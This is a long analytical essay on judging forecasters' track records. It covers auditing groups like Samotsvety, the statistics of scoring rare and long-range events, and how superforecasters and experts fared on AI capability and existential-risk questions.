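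Arb at first described the winning side as superforecasters, but corrected its review after a reader objected that the winning method had pooled a few dozen superforecasters with thousands of ordinary volunteers. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who worked for Good Judgment, confirmed that the pool was mixed and that there is no direct comparison between superforecasters and the analysts' market. They acknowledged that imprecise wording on the company's website had added to the confusion. They also noted that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, so he may have seen different data.

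The way the project combined its forecasts probably explains much of the gap. Its best method gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. Goldstein's team identified this method as the best after seeing the results, although several other methods came within 2% of it. The volunteers did about as well as the analysts when each group traded in its own prediction market, but a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Arb thinks the analysts might have closed much of the gap if someone had pooled their forecasts in the same way as the project's, but nobody tried it.

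Good Judgment has an indirect argument for its superforecasters. The following year, they had their own prediction market, and the company's chief data scientist found no significant difference in accuracy between that market and the pooling method that had beaten the analysts. Superforecasters would therefore plausibly have beaten the analysts' market too. The margin is unknown because the two comparisons used different questions in different years.

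The market may not have shown the analysts at their best either. Christian Ruhl pointed out in a comment on Arb's review that analysts specialize, so an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the price of the rouble. Analysts normally write reports, and *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) tried to score those instead, using readers who inferred probabilities from the text. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (Mandel, 2019) objected to the comparison. The readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 and closely tracked the accuracy of their own forecasts, so the scores may have reflected the readers' forecasting ability more than the analysts'.

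Goldstein's result supports buying forecasts from a large, well-run pool, but it doesn't show that a handful of superforecasters will be 30% more accurate than a client's own specialists.

### Samotsvety's record

Samotsvety, which supplies Sentinel's forecasters, has published enough of its record for an outsider to audit. Its home page quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that the group won the CSET-Foretell forecasting competition with a relative Brier score "around twice as good as the next-best team".

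The scores in Samotsvety's *Team achievements* don't match that description. In 2020 the team's relative score was −0.912 and the runner-up's was −0.062, a ratio of nearly 15. In 2021 the scores were −3.259 and −0.889, a ratio of nearly 4. The competition's professional forecasters scored −0.267 that year.

A relative score is the gap between a forecaster's Brier score and a typical participant's, so these ratios don't measure how much more accurate the team was. If a typical participant scores 0.20 and two teams score 0.18 and 0.19, the better team's relative score is twice as good, but its Brier score is only 5% lower. A relative score of −3.259 is also too large a gap to be an average, so it must be a total over many questions and depends partly on how many the team answered. Still, winning by a wide margin two years running is good evidence of skill.

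Only three people, Nuño Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland, earned those wins, while Samotsvety lists sixteen members. In 2020 the team came first although its members finished fifth, sixth and seventh individually, which illustrates how far a team's score can exceed its members'. Lifland's own entry conflicts with those rankings, because it puts him first in both seasons. The organizers may have recalculated the rankings later, and a buyer should ask whether that explains the difference.

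Twelve of the sixteen profiles include a Brier score from Good Judgment Open and the median for comparison. The scores are between 63% and 82% of the median, so all twelve members did better than the typical user. One member scored 0.208 against a median of 0.253, and another scored 0.226 against 0.313. The second member has the worse raw score but the better record, because that member's questions were harder. None of the twelve profiles includes the number of questions scored, so a buyer can't calculate a standard error. Fourteen of the sixteen profiles date from May 2023. Readers have to sign in to see the leaderboards behind the team's results.

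Samotsvety is open about some weak points in its record. It attributes its fourth place on another site to a single large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine. One member published a post-mortem of a bad forecast, which gave an 81% chance that the US Supreme Court would reject a legal theory about state legislatures and overturn a North Carolina ruling. The court rejected the theory but upheld the ruling, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.66. The forecaster refused to attribute the error to the 19% chance of being wrong, and blamed it partly on a base rate that wasn't specific enough.

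Samotsvety's track record doesn't include its forecasts of nuclear war and AI risk, but a client can score some of them. In October 2022, the group gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. Russia did not, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.026, though that is only one result.

On this evidence, a buyer could hire the three winners with some confidence that they are skilled at questions like those in the tournament. To judge the rest, the buyer would need their full forecasting histories.

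### Testing forecasters without waiting for outcomes

A promising forecaster may not have 225 resolved questions, and a client may not have a year to wait for them. The client can instead ask people to predict what other forecasters will say. Someone who can predict the crowd's average forecast can produce a fairly accurate forecast, and the score is available as soon as the others have answered. According to a newsletter article on the Forecasting Proficiency Test, such methods identify good forecasters almost as well as scoring against real outcomes does. But they reward agreement, so when most superforecasters underestimated AI progress, such a test would have favoured people who made the same mistake.

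FRI's test takes an hour. It explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from a team led by Mark Himmelstein. Its questions ask about quantities instead of yes-or-no events, as Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues describe in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*. For each question, the person gives five increasing values that together show how likely they think different outcomes are. When forecasting an oil price, for example, they might give a value that they think the price has a one-in-four chance of staying below.

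If the 75% is the square of an ordinary correlation, that correlation is 0.87. The year-to-year correlation in the Good Judgment Project was 0.65, which explains only 42% of the variance. An hour's test is unlikely to predict accuracy better than a whole year of forecasting, so the two studies probably measured accuracy differently. The test looks useful for screening candidates, but a buyer shouldn't use it to overrule a long track record.

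General intelligence tests are much weaker predictors. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy, but the correlation in Mellers and colleagues' 2015 study was only 0.22, which explains about 5% of the variance. The volunteers in that study were already well above average, which shrinks the correlation, but a buyer will usually be choosing among able people too. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) describes a quicker procedure that selects cognitive tests to suit each person, since some tests are better for identifying weak forecasters and others for separating the best from the good.

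Forecasters' written explanations may also help. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) studied geopolitical forecasts on a public site and financial analysts' earnings forecasts, and showed that software could identify skilled forecasters from their writing alone. Self-assessments are less useful. Yagudin later pointed to research in which forecasters' accounts of their own expertise and thinking patterns did not help predict who would be consistently accurate.

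### Records to request

A group that has kept proper records should be able to supply the following:

- Every forecast from an agreed period, including the bad ones, with the exact question and how it resolved. If the group has to withhold confidential work, it should say how many forecasts it left out.
- The date of each first forecast and each update, so that the buyer can score everyone at the same distance from the outcome, such as 90 days.
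- What a crowd, a rival or a simple base rate gave for the same question on the same date.
- The name or a permanent pseudonym of whoever made each forecast, and a list of the people who will work on the commission.
- The method the group used to combine its members' forecasts, and whether it chose that method before or after seeing the outcomes.
- Every tournament the group or its members entered, with the final placing and the number of questions answered.
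- A note of which questions depended on the same election, war or other event.
- All forecasts below 5%, with a count of how many of those events happened.
- The reasoning behind a few of its worst forecasts, written before the outcome was known.

With these records, the buyer can repeat the Good Judgment Project's test on a small scale by picking the forecasters in the group who did best in the first half of the period and checking how they did in the second.

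## Judging how far accuracy carries to long-range and rare events

A buyer who has checked a group's records knows how well it forecasts fairly common events that resolve within months. Most Good Judgment Project forecasts looked one to six months ahead. The AI catastrophes that worry governments may be decades away and may never have happened before, so relying on the record means extrapolating from near events to distant ones and from common events to rare ones. Researchers have some direct evidence about accuracy on distant events, but the arithmetic of scoring limits what anyone can learn about accuracy on rare ones.

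### Why old long-range forecasts teach so little

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), reviews past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Muehlhauser found plenty of them but could learn little from them. Many were too vague to score. For example, people predicted in 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they never defined "reliable". Others were precise but can't be checked now, because the statistics don't exist or the sources disagree. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so a wrong prediction made with 55% confidence looks the same as one made with 95%. Muehlhauser also rarely had a simple rule or a poll from the time to compare with the forecasts, so it was hard to tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult to make. Forecasters often had little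 incentive to be accurate, because nobody had planned to check their predictions.

Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of several hundred old forecasts, but it also had problems. The researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, someone predicted in 1975 which antennas NASA-style deep-space stations would have in 1985, and the researchers marked the prediction wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Muehlhauser advised readers not to draw major conclusions from the results.

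Tetlock's work came closest to what Muehlhauser wanted. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's first study declined toward chance five years out. When Muehlhauser looked up the scores, he found a smaller decline than he had assumed, because the experts weren't very accurate even on short-range forecasts. Their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead, and about 16 points for longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to 13%.

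Superforecasters started out more accurate than ordinary forecasters. Muehlhauser reproduced an unpublished chart from the Good Judgment Project that shows how well each group distinguished events that happened from those that didn't. Ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance 375 days before a question closed, while superforecasters did much better, and roughly as well as they did at 125 days. Superforecasters' accuracy might decline slowly over longer periods too, but the chart ends after about a year.

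### The 25-year study

Tetlock had also asked a few questions that nobody could fully score until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988, 13 people, including four nuclear weapons specialists, estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people, including 11 nuclear weapons specialists, did the same. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions, a subject in which nine of them specialized.

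The table shows the average Brier scores. The base-rate forecasts benefit from hindsight, because they give every country the frequency that turned out to be correct.

| Subject and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
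| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists clearly beat the generalists, as well as the base rate at 10 and 25 years. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to the others, compared with the generalists' 52% and 13%. On borders, the specialists had no advantage, and errors grew with the forecast horizon about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

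In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues (2024) accepted the explanation of one commentator, Treisman, that building a bomb takes well-understood steps and a government that wants one, whereas borders move for many local reasons. Expertise helps most when causes are regular enough for specialists to learn but not so obvious that everybody knows them. The specialists' ability to rank countries by nuclear risk hardly declined as they forecast further ahead. Given one country that went nuclear and one that didn't, their forecasts would have put the two in the right order 98% of the time at 5 years and 97% at 25. For border changes, the figure fell from 86% to 75%.

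A study by Tetlock and colleagues is the best evidence that people can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but only three countries in it (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status. Its forecast periods also overlap, so Pakistan's 1998 tests counted as an event in the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts from 1997. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance, and acknowledged that a small study of easy questions in a calm period couldn't settle the question.

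A bigger limitation for a buyer is that the study compared specialists with educated generalists, neither selected for past accuracy. The group that led at five years still led at 25, which is encouraging, but the study can't show how a team chosen for its scores on short-range questions would have done.

### Accuracy by distance on public sites

Public forecasting sites have far more data, and the accuracy of their predictions seems to depend little on how far ahead they look. For Rethink Priorities, a research organization, Charles Dillon analysed 47,548 predictions from the hobbyist site PredictionBook. Predictions less than a year ahead had an average Brier score of 0.162 (lower is better), while those more than five years ahead scored 0.140. On Metaculus, scores got slightly worse with distance, from 0.151 within a year to 0.169 for the longest-range group.

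Comparing average scores for short-range and long-range forecasts can mislead, because people ask different questions about the distant future. Suppose a site's one-month questions are about close elections and its ten-year questions are about whether stable monarchies will become republics. Users might score 0.20 on the elections and 0.05 on the monarchies, where lower is better. Long-range forecasts would then have better average scores than short-range ones, even though each monarchy question would still be easier to forecast a month before its deadline than ten years before.

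A fairer test is to compare early and late forecasts on the same question. niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, did this with data from both sites and found that later forecasts were generally more accurate, as expected. Across all questions, the correlation between how far ahead a forecast was made and its error was close to zero. niplav's estimates of how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance ranged from one day to 18 years, depending on the site and the curve fitted to the same overall data, so a buyer can't use them to set a cut-off.

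Few long-range questions are available for the fairer test. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* reports that Metaculus had only eight resolved questions with forecasts made five years before the outcome.

Dillon found that events on both sites happened less often than users expected, and that the gap was wider for forecasts further into the future. He suspects people are reluctant to give a low probability to something that sounds plausible and has years to happen. This is a reason to ask a group for the base rate behind a high long-range estimate, but Dillon didn't offer his results as a formula for correcting other people's forecasts.

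Prediction markets have a similar problem for a different reason. Page and Clemen (2013) studied 1,787 markets and found that prices were reasonably well calibrated near the deadline but significantly biased for distant events. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) attributes much of the long-range problem to traders' reluctance to tie up money for years when it could earn a return elsewhere. Members of a paid panel don't have to tie up money, so the bias in market prices isn't good evidence about their foresight. A market's accuracy just before the outcome isn't good evidence about it either. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) reports low average errors for most of 679 contracts on the betting site Polymarket, but measures them only seven days and one day before resolution.

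### Why scores say little about rare events

Suppose a client has a set of independent questions about possible disasters, each with a true chance of 1%. Forecaster A says 1% every time and forecaster B says 0.1%. B's forecasts are too low by a factor of ten, which could easily change a decision about a safeguard. The client wants to know how many questions it would need to score to tell that A is better.

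On each question, the gap is B's score minus A's, so a positive gap favours A. Under the Brier score, a disaster gives B 0.998001 and A 0.9801, a gap of 0.017901. If there is no disaster, B gets 0.000001 and A gets 0.0001, a gap of −0.000099. The average gap is

0.01 × 0.017901 − 0.99 × 0.000099 = 0.000081.

The gap has only two possible values, which are 0.018 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.018 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.00179. Over n questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.00179/√n. The average gap equals two standard errors when

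0.000081 = 2 × 0.00179/√n,

which gives √n ≈ 44.2 and n ≈ 2,000.

The same steps work for the logarithmic score. When a disaster happens, B's penalty is larger than A's by ln(0.01/0.001), or 2.303. When it doesn't, B's penalty is smaller by ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.00905.

| Step | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Gap if the disaster happens | 0.017901 | 2.303 |
| Gap if it does not | −0.000099 | −0.00905 |
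| Average gap | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.00179 | 0.230 |
| Questions for two standard errors | about 2,000 | about 1,100 |

Almost no forecaster will ever answer even 1,100 questions about disasters. An 80% chance of passing the two-standard-error test requires roughly twice that many, as in the comparison of two teams.

The problem gets worse as events get rarer. Suppose one forecaster gives the true chance, p, and the other gives a different estimate, s. For the Brier score, the number of questions needed simplifies to n = 16p(1 − p)/(p − s)². If s is a tenth of p, n is roughly 20/p, or about 200 questions for events with a 10% chance and 20,000 for events with a 0.1% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that it could take millions of forecasts fits events with a chance of around one in 100,000.

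Two standard errors is a strict test. If the client knew that either A or B was exactly right, three disasters in 300 questions would favour A by 68 to 1. But in practice, clients can't narrow the possibilities to two, and disasters aren't independent.

A short record can also favour the worse forecaster. If 100 questions each ask about a disaster with a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens. B then scores better under both rules, and a client who hires the top scorer gets the forecaster who underestimates disasters.

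Something like this may have happened with nuclear war. In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues' nuclear specialists gave an average 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the generalists gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 on the 10- and 25-year questions against the generalists' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the true risk was 5% a year or almost nothing. They recommend the logarithmic score for extreme risks because it gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss such risks.

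### What could justify the extrapolation

A client may still have good reason to prefer proven forecasters when scores can't show who is right. In short-range studies, the more accurate forecasters tended to weigh opposing arguments, revise their estimates well in response to new evidence, and distinguish finer degrees of probability. These habits should help with any question where there is evidence to weigh. Tetlock and colleagues argue that ignoring proven forecasters entirely would require certainty that some abrupt change had made their past accuracy irrelevant. The sceptics they describe worry more about false reassurance than about missing a chance to improve foresight.

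Knowledge of base rates may also carry over, even to events that look unique. Mellers and colleagues note the argument that every event is unique in some way. An experienced forecaster estimating the damage from an AI-enabled cyberattack will at least look for earlier attacks and ask how similar they were.

Coherence is easier to test. If the chance of an event is 1% every year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Some people add the yearly chances and get 100%, while others give an answer close to 1%. Tetlock's forecasters came closer to the correct calculation than to simple addition, and the nuclear specialists, who were also more accurate, came closest.

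The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war show how a buyer could check this. The table compares each group's average forecasts with what its own ten-year figure would imply if the risk stayed constant.

| Period | Specialists' forecast | Implied by their 5% | Generalists' forecast | Implied by their 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

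The specialists look much more consistent than the generalists. Part of the generalists' shortfall may come from averaging forecasts that differed widely, and someone who expects the risk to fall can reasonably give lower long-range figures. A buyer also can't judge from coherence whether the starting figure is right, since a forecaster who put the risk at 0.01% a year and compounded it perfectly would be just as coherent. Here, knowing which group had been more accurate would hardly have changed the long-range estimate, because the two groups nearly agreed about the next 50 and 100 years.

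Another argument for using long-range forecasts is that nothing better is available. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) used XPT forecasts to assess whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the danger of engineered pandemics. Clancy called them the gold standard for this purpose because many people with track records had debated the risks with subject experts and had incentives to do well. He thinks anyone who rejects these forecasts as the default should have to explain why. This is reasonable when a decision can't wait, but the best available forecasts may still be poor.

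### What would defeat it

The extrapolation fails if the process that produces the events changes. Sentinel's cyberattack estimate drew on three email worms from the early 2000s. If AI lets many more people carry out attacks of that size, the old frequency will be too low, and a forecaster who has learned to stay close to base rates may adjust too little. Tetlock and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own best forecasters, who followed the constant-risk calculation most closely and so could be more prone to error when the risk suddenly rises.

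Some risks have no good base rate to adjust, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued about loss of control over AI. Forecasters must then choose between loose analogies, and a record of adjusting good base rates is weak evidence that they can do this well. They also can't learn from their mistakes, because the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND.

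Narayanan and Kapoor's point about shared bias also applies to long-range forecasts. Averaging 25 people's estimates cuts their independent errors to about a fifth but leaves a shared error at full size. Dillon expects shared errors to be common in long-range forecasts, since a pandemic or a change in economic growth can upset predictions on many subjects. In the XPT, short-run accuracy did not correlate with views on long-run risk, so picking the most accurate participants would not have settled the disagreement about that risk.

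### How much weight each kind of question can bear

For forecasts of AI capabilities over the next year or so, a group's good track record deserves substantial weight, though the record should include questions about AI. The events are close, many have probabilities well above zero, and the client will soon see the results. For forecasts three to five years out, the record is still useful, but the client should expect some loss of accuracy and ask for regular updates.

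For harm within a few years, the weight a client gives to forecasters' past accuracy should depend on the probability as well as the deadline. Sentinel gives a 14% chance of a $15 billion cyberattack. Its forecasters can have dozens of scored forecasts near that probability, and there are past attacks to count. But past scores can't show whether its 1.6% for an attack that causes a stock market crash is better than 0.5%, so a client has to rely mainly on the history of crashes and the forecasters' reasons.

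Some questions about the next 10 to 25 years involve slow changes with well-understood causes, such as which countries will be able to make their own advanced AI chips. The nuclear results suggest that forecasts on such questions deserve moderate trust, and that a forecaster's knowledge of the causes may matter more than their general forecasting record.

A forecaster's track record should count for very little when judging their estimates of catastrophe over several decades. Suppose the XPT's median AI expert was right to put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and its median superforecaster was wrong to put it at 0.38%. It would take about 680 independent questions of that kind for their Brier scores to show this at two standard errors. There is only one such question, and no one could score it if extinction occurred.

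A client can still check whether the disagreement would change its decision. Clancy estimated that the XPT's domain experts expected about 20 times as much yearly mortality from engineered pandemics as its superforecasters did. In his model, the benefits of faster science outweigh the harms if the added mortality is below roughly 0.15% a year, and he judged the forecasts to be well below that. For extinction, the experts' estimate of yearly risk was about 140 times the superforecasters', enough to reverse the conclusion for someone who places a high value on the long-run future. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters, but a client can't confirm that he was right from their scores on short-range questions.

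## Checking how forecasters have done on AI questions

A client who wants forecasts about AI can look at how forecasters have done on AI questions, as well as at a group's record on elections and wars. Researchers have been scoring AI forecasts since 2022. Most forecasters, including many with excellent records on other subjects, underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve.

### Steinhardt's contest

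In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. The two best-known benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

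Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the first predictions with the results. The best score on the MATH benchmark in August 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far upper tail of the forecasters' probability distributions. Their forecasts for the other two benchmarks were closer. They somewhat underestimated progress in video recognition and somewhat overestimated progress in classifying images altered to fool the system.

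The record MATH score came out on the day of the deadline. If it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland of Samotsvety, who took part, thought this limit might explain the MMLU miss but probably not the MATH one.

Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast, choosing the group for its track record and its interest in AI. Samotsvety had no such limit on its distributions. It gave roughly a 75% chance that the best score would still be below 50.3% in 2026, and AI reached that score four years early. Steinhardt didn't think insiders would have done better. Hypermind's MATH forecasts had looked aggressive to him when they came out, and most machine-learning researchers seemed to expect less progress than Hypermind did.

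People who followed AI closely did better in the next round. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks Metaculus's crowd about level with Steinhardt's own forecasts, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The ranking is based on only two benchmarks. The XPT's questions were about 2024, so Steinhardt compared its forecasts with a later Metaculus forecast instead of an outcome. Still, Hypermind's forecasters had missed badly on MMLU two years in a row. Metaculus has separately analysed all the AI forecasts on its site and found that they clearly beat naive baselines.

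### The XPT and its first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with roughly equal numbers of superforecasters and domain experts. According to Clancy, participants first forecast alone, then debated online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. FRI then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate, after which everyone forecast again individually. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament. FRI wanted persuasion as well as accuracy, so it designed the process to reward written arguments that improved other people's forecasts, according to its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

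By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred, including one on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts.

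| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The less closely the four results were linked, the worse they reflect on the superforecasters. The following estimates treat each group as a single forecaster. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' imply about 1 in 500, which would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But better language models helped with all four. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the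 experts. That would favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile and not statistically significant. Experts did worse on climate technology, which helps explain why they weren't more accurate overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts' lead on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress.

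Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule failed on the AI benchmarks, so its success came from subjects where less changed.

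The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule. This is a good reason for anyone paying for a panel to ask for a trend line alongside its forecast.

### What the XPT can't settle about long-run risk

FRI found no link between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on the chance of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

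A short test measures skill poorly, so the result doesn't show that skill is irrelevant. Measuring skill with an unreliable test multiplies its correlation with other measures by the square root of the test's reliability. For the Good Judgment Project's 199 questions, reliability (measured by internal consistency) was about 0.88. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that reliability would fall to about 0.58 with 38 equally informative questions and 0.13 with four.

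Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and beliefs about AI risk is 0.3. The measured correlation would be about 0.23 if skill were scored on 38 questions and 0.11 if it were scored on four. With 169 people, a correlation must be about 0.15 to be two standard errors from zero, so an analysis of the XPT could detect the link using all 38 questions but probably not using only the four AI results. If the 38 questions overlap so much that they carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the measured correlation would fall to 0.16 and be hard to detect even with the full set.

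A score that combines subjects could also hide a connection between forecasters' accuracy on AI and their views on catastrophe. People who expect little to change and think catastrophe is unlikely will score well on slow-moving subjects and badly on AI, and the two could cancel out in the combined score.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

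### LEAP and the annual surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) designed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to survey the same people frequently for three years, so that it can see who changes their mind and who turns out to be right. FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts disagree widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between people and half to each person's own uncertainty.

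The table compares some LEAP forecasts with what happened. The first, second and fourth rows come from Todd, a panelist. Todd forecast 32% for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 23% for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Both forecasts were higher than most of the panel's.

| Question | Typical forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by end of 2026 | Below 32% | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
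| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score by end of 2026 | Below 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

The forecasts of task length, measured by how long a task takes a skilled person, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) quickly went out of date. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which the forecasters had not expected until about December.

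Panelists have raised their forecasts of how much impact AI will have by 2040. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and the experts' average rose by 0.20. The superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do.

FRI revised its report of one early LEAP result. It had asked panelists to predict what other panelists would conclude about the speed of AI progress, then reported the answers as the panelists' own probabilities. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the problem.

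FRI's chief executive has written that typical experts and superforecasters have been disappointing on AI capabilities, and that it would be more useful to know whom to trust. FRI is using LEAP to look for "top AI forecasters". If fast progress was the right answer to nearly every resolved question, the top scorers will include people who are simply optimistic about AI progress. To pick out the skilled ones, FRI will need a second set of questions, including some where fast progress is the wrong answer.

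People recruited through an AI newsletter and social media have done surprisingly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Most LEAP panelists, forecasting later, expected a lower score even by the end of 2026. The survey respondents underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual), and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs (88% forecast, 81% actual). Their worst miss was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

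Half of these forecasters expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their short-range forecasts were about as accurate as those of the forecasters who expected it later, so short-range scores in this survey, as in the XPT, give a client little reason to prefer one long-range view over another.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third, describes similar errors in Planned Obsolescence. Cotra overestimated almost every benchmark but underestimated revenue, predicting $17 billion. Part of the revenue error may come from the survey's starting figure, which was probably too low.

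### The Millennium problem and the withdrawn dates

Forecasters also failed to foresee AI's success in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Todd, a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem of this kind. LEAP's median expert later gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September, though formal validation could take several years.

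A single event that happens despite a 5% forecast proves little about the forecaster, but this one is harder to excuse as bad luck because it followed several years of errors in the same direction.

Forecasts of when AI will surpass people at nearly everything can't be scored yet, but some groups have changed theirs. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. It then moved its expected dates later, but in August 2026 it reported that they had become slightly earlier again and that it felt somewhat more confident. On 10 November it published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

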